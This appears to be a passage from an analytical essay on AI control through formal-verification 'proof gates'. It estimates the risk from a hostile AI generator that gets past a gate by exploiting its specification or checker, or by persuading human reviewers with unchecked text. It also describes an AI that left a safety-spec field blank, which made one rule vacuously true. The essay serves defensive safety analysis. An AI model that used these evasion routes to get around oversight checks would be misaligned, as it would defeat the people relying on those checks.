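Engineers have reasoned similarly about nuclear reactors. The Sizewell B plant in the UK has two systems that can shut its reactor down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults, and its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

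People can't normally multiply the failure rates of two such systems, since nobody can assume that their failures are independent, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. But Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that does work:

> P(both fail in an emergency) ≤ P(the complex system fails) × P(the simple system is imperfect).

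The simple system is "imperfect" if it would fail in at least one emergency. Whether it has such a flaw is fixed, and knowing it does not help predict whether the complex system will fail today. The bound is cautious because it assumes that the simple system, if imperfect, fails every time it is needed as a backup.

A proof gate also pairs a complex component with a simple one, but this argument fails if the generator is hostile. A hostile generator can look for a flaw in the gate and misbehave only once it has found one, so its behavior depends heavily on whether the gate has a flaw it can find. A generator that has behaved well in a million tests might still misbehave at the first opportunity, so people can't use its test record as its failure rate. They have to use *a*, the chance that it is hostile, and assume that a hostile generator will exploit any flaw it can find.

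### Three ways past the gate

Suppose a hostile generator can get harm past the gate by exploiting the specification, by exploiting the checker or the software and hardware beneath it, or by persuading a human reader with unchecked text. Give these routes success probabilities of 2%, 1% and 5%, and assume they are independent. The generator fails only if all three routes fail:

> *h* = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 7.8%.

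People can then tolerate a 0.13% chance that the generator is hostile. Improving one route at a time changes this as follows:

| Improvement | *h* | Highest tolerable *a* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 0.13% |
| A perfect checker | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| A perfect specification | 6.0% | 0.17% |
| No unchecked text | 3.0% | 0.33% |

Discarding the generator's explanation helps far more here than making the checker perfect, which hardly helps. All of this assumes that the generator can't act on the world while it works, since an agent with internet access would have a fourth route to causing harm.

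In 2009, Rushby ranked the dangers of formal verification in much the same order. His main worry was wrongly formalized requirements, followed by gaps in what the proof covered, with a faulty prover "a distant third". He suggested that careful assessors might put each of the first two dangers at about 1 in 10,000 and a faulty prover at 1 in 100,000. A perfect prover would then lower the total only from 2.1 to 2 in 10,000.

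But Rushby was thinking of honest engineers. He worried little about provers partly because he knew of no false claim that had ever passed from one into wider use. That record is good evidence about *e* but poor evidence about *h*. The Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers, so 1% may be much too optimistic for an unverified checker facing a capable attacker. If the figure were 30%, *h* would be about 35%, and a perfect checker would cut it to 6.9%. Perfecting a checker therefore makes little difference only when the checker is already good.

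### What the model leaves out

The three routes probably aren't independent, because a generator clever enough to exploit one may well be able to exploit the others. This has only a limited effect on *h*, which would be 5% (the chance for the easiest route) if the same generators succeeded on every route, and 8% if no generator could use more than one.

A connection between the generator and the gate matters much more. *h* is the chance of success given that the generator is hostile, so if the generator or a closely related model helped write the specification, *h* has to reflect how good that specification would be if its author were hostile too. The estimated chance of success through the specification might then be 50% instead of 2%. That would raise *h* to 53% and lower the tolerable *a* to about 0.02%, almost as low as with no gate.

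Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, *C*, for anything that could defeat both systems at once. In their example, the complex system fails once in 1,000 emergencies, the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and *C* is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the first two figures and adding *C* gives a total of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If engineers improved both systems until each of the first two figures was 1 in 10,000, their product would drop to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

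Two safeguards can fail from the same cause, as happened on an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in others. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps and used whichever one seemed healthier, but that one had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but its warning never reached the crew because the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the pumps and the alarm. A company could make the same mistake with a gate by having human reviewers look only at outputs that the generator had flagged as risky.

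The number of jobs also matters. If a hostile generator has an independent 1% chance of success on each of 100 jobs in a year, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so over the whole year the gate is not much better than no gate.

The acceptable chance of harm also depends on the size of the harm. If people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million-dollar accident, they can accept only a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion-dollar accident for the same expected loss. That is lower than the 1 in a million chance of harm from honest mistakes, so the formula gives a negative limit for *a*, and even a generator with perfect motives would be too risky to use.

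The formula covers only harm from outputs that pass the gate, but a gate can also do harm by blocking something useful. Littlewood and Rushby count an unnecessary shutdown as a separate kind of failure with its own consequences. A gate that rejects an urgent security update, or a generator that withholds the proof for it, could do users serious harm.

### Does a more capable generator always need more trust?

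One worry about proof gates is that *h* grows as AI systems become more capable. People might install a gate, measure how well it resists today's generators, and then connect next year's generator to it.

Moon and Varshney argue that an AI's capability doesn't matter for one kind of gate, because "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." They verify the ordinary software that carries out an AI agent's actions, rather than verifying the AI or asking it for proofs. They treat the AI as a procedure that might return any action on a fixed list. For a small agent framework called PocketFlow, they proved that the software reads files only inside one folder, uses only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps. The proof covers every possible request from the AI, so it holds however capable the AI is.

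The proof protects people only if the agent can act solely through the verified software and the policy matches what people intended. If the policy lets the agent run any command on the computer, the proof guarantees very little. The proof also doesn't cover lying or manipulation, because it applies to the agent's actions and not to what its words mean.

The disagreement mostly goes away if we split *h* in two:

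> *h* = P(the gate has a usable gap) × P(the generator finds it, given that it exists).

A more capable generator is more likely to find a gap in the gate, but its capability doesn't make a gap more likely to exist. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the gate has a gap, and today's generator has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists. Then *h* is 1%, and people can tolerate a 1% chance of hostility. If next year's generator has a 95% chance of finding the gap, *h* rises to 19% and the tolerable *a* falls to about 0.05%, even with the same gate. But *h* can never exceed 20%, however capable generators become. If the chance of a gap were reduced to 1 in 10,000, the gate would be good enough for any generator.

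So Moon and Varshney are right that capability can't defeat a gate that has no gaps, but there are limits to how confident anyone should be that a gate has none. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because some doubt always remains about whether the requirements were right. If we apply the same rule to proof gates, nobody could credibly claim that motives are irrelevant to a harm for which *r* is one in a million.

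Human readers don't have a fixed ceiling of this kind. A checker either has a bug or doesn't, but a sufficiently skilful writer might persuade almost anyone of something, so *h* could keep rising towards 100% on this route.

### Four uses compared

How much trust people need depends mainly on which routes are open, and that varies with what they want from the generator:

| Use | Specification | Checker and what runs beneath it | Human readers | Trust still needed |
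|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed mathematical statement | Nearly closed if people wrote it and have studied it for years | Narrow with several checkers, including verified ones | Closed if people use only the verdict | Very little |
| A software component with a full specification | Partly open, through requirements nobody wrote down and choices the specification permits | Open, because the compiler, runtime and chip must also behave | Closed if people discard comments and explanations | Some |
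| A plan that acts on the physical world | Wide open, because the proof depends on a model of the world | Open, including sensors and machinery | Usually open, because somebody has to approve the plan | A lot |
| Advice in prose | No specification to meet | Nothing to check | Wide open | As much as with no gate |

When the mathematical statement is fixed, mistakes also usually do little harm, so people can choose a higher *r*. The generator's motives arguably hardly matter here.

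The software row covers a wide range. A sorting program with a stable order and no network access is close to the mathematical case, but a web browser isn't, because nobody could write down everything it should do. Much of the benefit comes from choosing small components that have only inputs and outputs, then arranging the larger system so that its safety depends on them.

Requiring proofs may still be worthwhile for physical plans. If the model of a robot arm is sound, requiring a proof that the arm never leaves a marked area rules out many harmful plans, though a hostile generator still chooses among the plans that remain.

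Most valuable work spans more than one row. A consultant's report on a factory might contain verified control software, a plan for installing it, and ten pages of recommendations, each of which needs a different level of trust.

### Is a gate enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to saying that gating is enough, since they call provable safety the only path to controllable advanced AI. In their example of terrorists who use AI to make a virus, the system that designs the virus, the chips that run the system, the factory that sells the chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof before doing anything. Having several gates would help a lot if they failed independently, since a hostile generator with a 10% chance of getting past each of five gates would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past them all. But the gates would share some weaknesses. If biologists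 had wrongly defined a safe DNA sequence, the design system and the synthesis machine would both accept the same dangerous one.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument against other methods is that a clever adversary can manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence. "The only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof," they write. That is a fair objection to relying on tests and interviews, but it also applies to their proposal. People have to use measurements, not proof, to find out whether a mathematical model matches a real machine, and an adversary can interfere with measurements. Their list of unsolved problems includes sensors that provably report the truth, hardware that detects every physically possible attack, and limits on the error in models of physical devices. Until somebody solves these, their case for gating is much stronger for software than for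 laboratories.

A more recent and less ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), places no restrictions on how people build an AI agent. It requires only that some or all of the actions the agent proposes come with a short certificate that they satisfy an agreed rule. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing its private data. This would make gates much easier to use between companies that don't trust each other, but it doesn't improve the rule itself.

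Other researchers who apply formal methods to AI security see a proof gate as one layer of defence among several. In their view, a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world, and it doesn't block side channels such as timing or memory faults. They would rather verify programs that only turn inputs into outputs, and harden infrastructure such as the power grid and remote login software, than write specifications for human values or prove that an AI system is good. They accept that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could probably escape from a verified box. But they are betting that AI systems will become superhuman at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, which would leave a period in which proof gates are very useful.

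The formula supports the layered view. If training and testing reduce *a* to 1% and a gate reduces *h* to 1%, the risk from a hostile generator is about 1 in 10,000, far lower than either method could achieve alone. Despite their strong claim about capability, Moon and Varshney also want people to combine verification with sandboxes, adversarial testing and alignment work.

Critics who worry about false confidence also have a good point, and the formula shows when it applies. In the example with three routes, the gate cuts *h* from 100% to 7.8%, a factor of about 13. If people respond by using generators that are more than 13 times as likely to be hostile, they face more risk than before they had a gate. A company could easily increase its risk this way if it decided that a verified pipeline no longer needs carefully tested AI systems and switched to a cheap one from an unknown supplier.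 It could also do so by keeping the same generator but giving it work in which an accident would be 20 times as bad.

This argument is about how people use gates, and it doesn't show that gates fail. Seat belts would be useless if drivers responded to them by driving 13 times as dangerously, but most drivers don't. Still, the word "verified" is unusually reassuring, and people would be safer if the gate's report also listed what the specification left out.

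### Will defences improve faster than attacks?

One hopeful reply is that AI progress helps defenders as well as attackers, and may help defenders more. This seems right for checkers. AI systems helped find the soundness bugs of 2026, but they also helped write verified checkers, which give defenders a lasting advantage.

Proofs are also becoming less expensive. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is a case study by a formal-methods specialist who used many AI agents to do research and engineering under machine verification. It concludes that at AI speed, verification is "not only economical but essential to productivity", contrary to the old assumption that it is an expensive extra. This was one project run by an expert, so other teams may not get the same results. If they do, much more software could be required to pass proof checks, but the lower cost wouldn't make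 the specifications any more accurate.

AI systems can also help with specifications, though the evidence is more mixed. Rushby recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove properties that should follow from it. This catches many flaws. When researchers ran automated analysis on a set of specifications that people had checked only by eye, they found flaws in most of them. An AI system could try thousands of such challenges overnight.

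Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications for two small agents. They hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety rules, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. Automatic checks confirmed that weakened or deliberately faulty versions of the proof would fail. For comparison, they ran the same process with the code visible. One of the agents didn't fit the standard template for safety rules, and the AI that could see the code left part of the template blank, which made a rule about that part vacuously true. The specification still passed every automatic check, and the verifier accepted the final proof. The AI probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but a hostile one could have left the same blank on purpose.

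Progress on physical plans depends on learning more about cells, materials and weather, and AI systems can speed up that learning only as much as the pace of experiments allows. AI systems are also becoming more persuasive, and there is little reason to expect readers to become equally good at resisting them.

Suppose that over a few years the chance of success through the checker falls from 1% to 0.1%, and through the specification from 2% to 1%, while the chance of persuading a reader rises from 5% to 10%. Then *h* rises from 7.8% to 11%, even though defenders have made large gains on two of the three routes. If people discard the unchecked text, *h* instead falls from 3% to 1.1%. Defenders may well outpace attackers this way on software whose explanations nobody needs to read, but they can't do so for advice, because the text is what people asked for.
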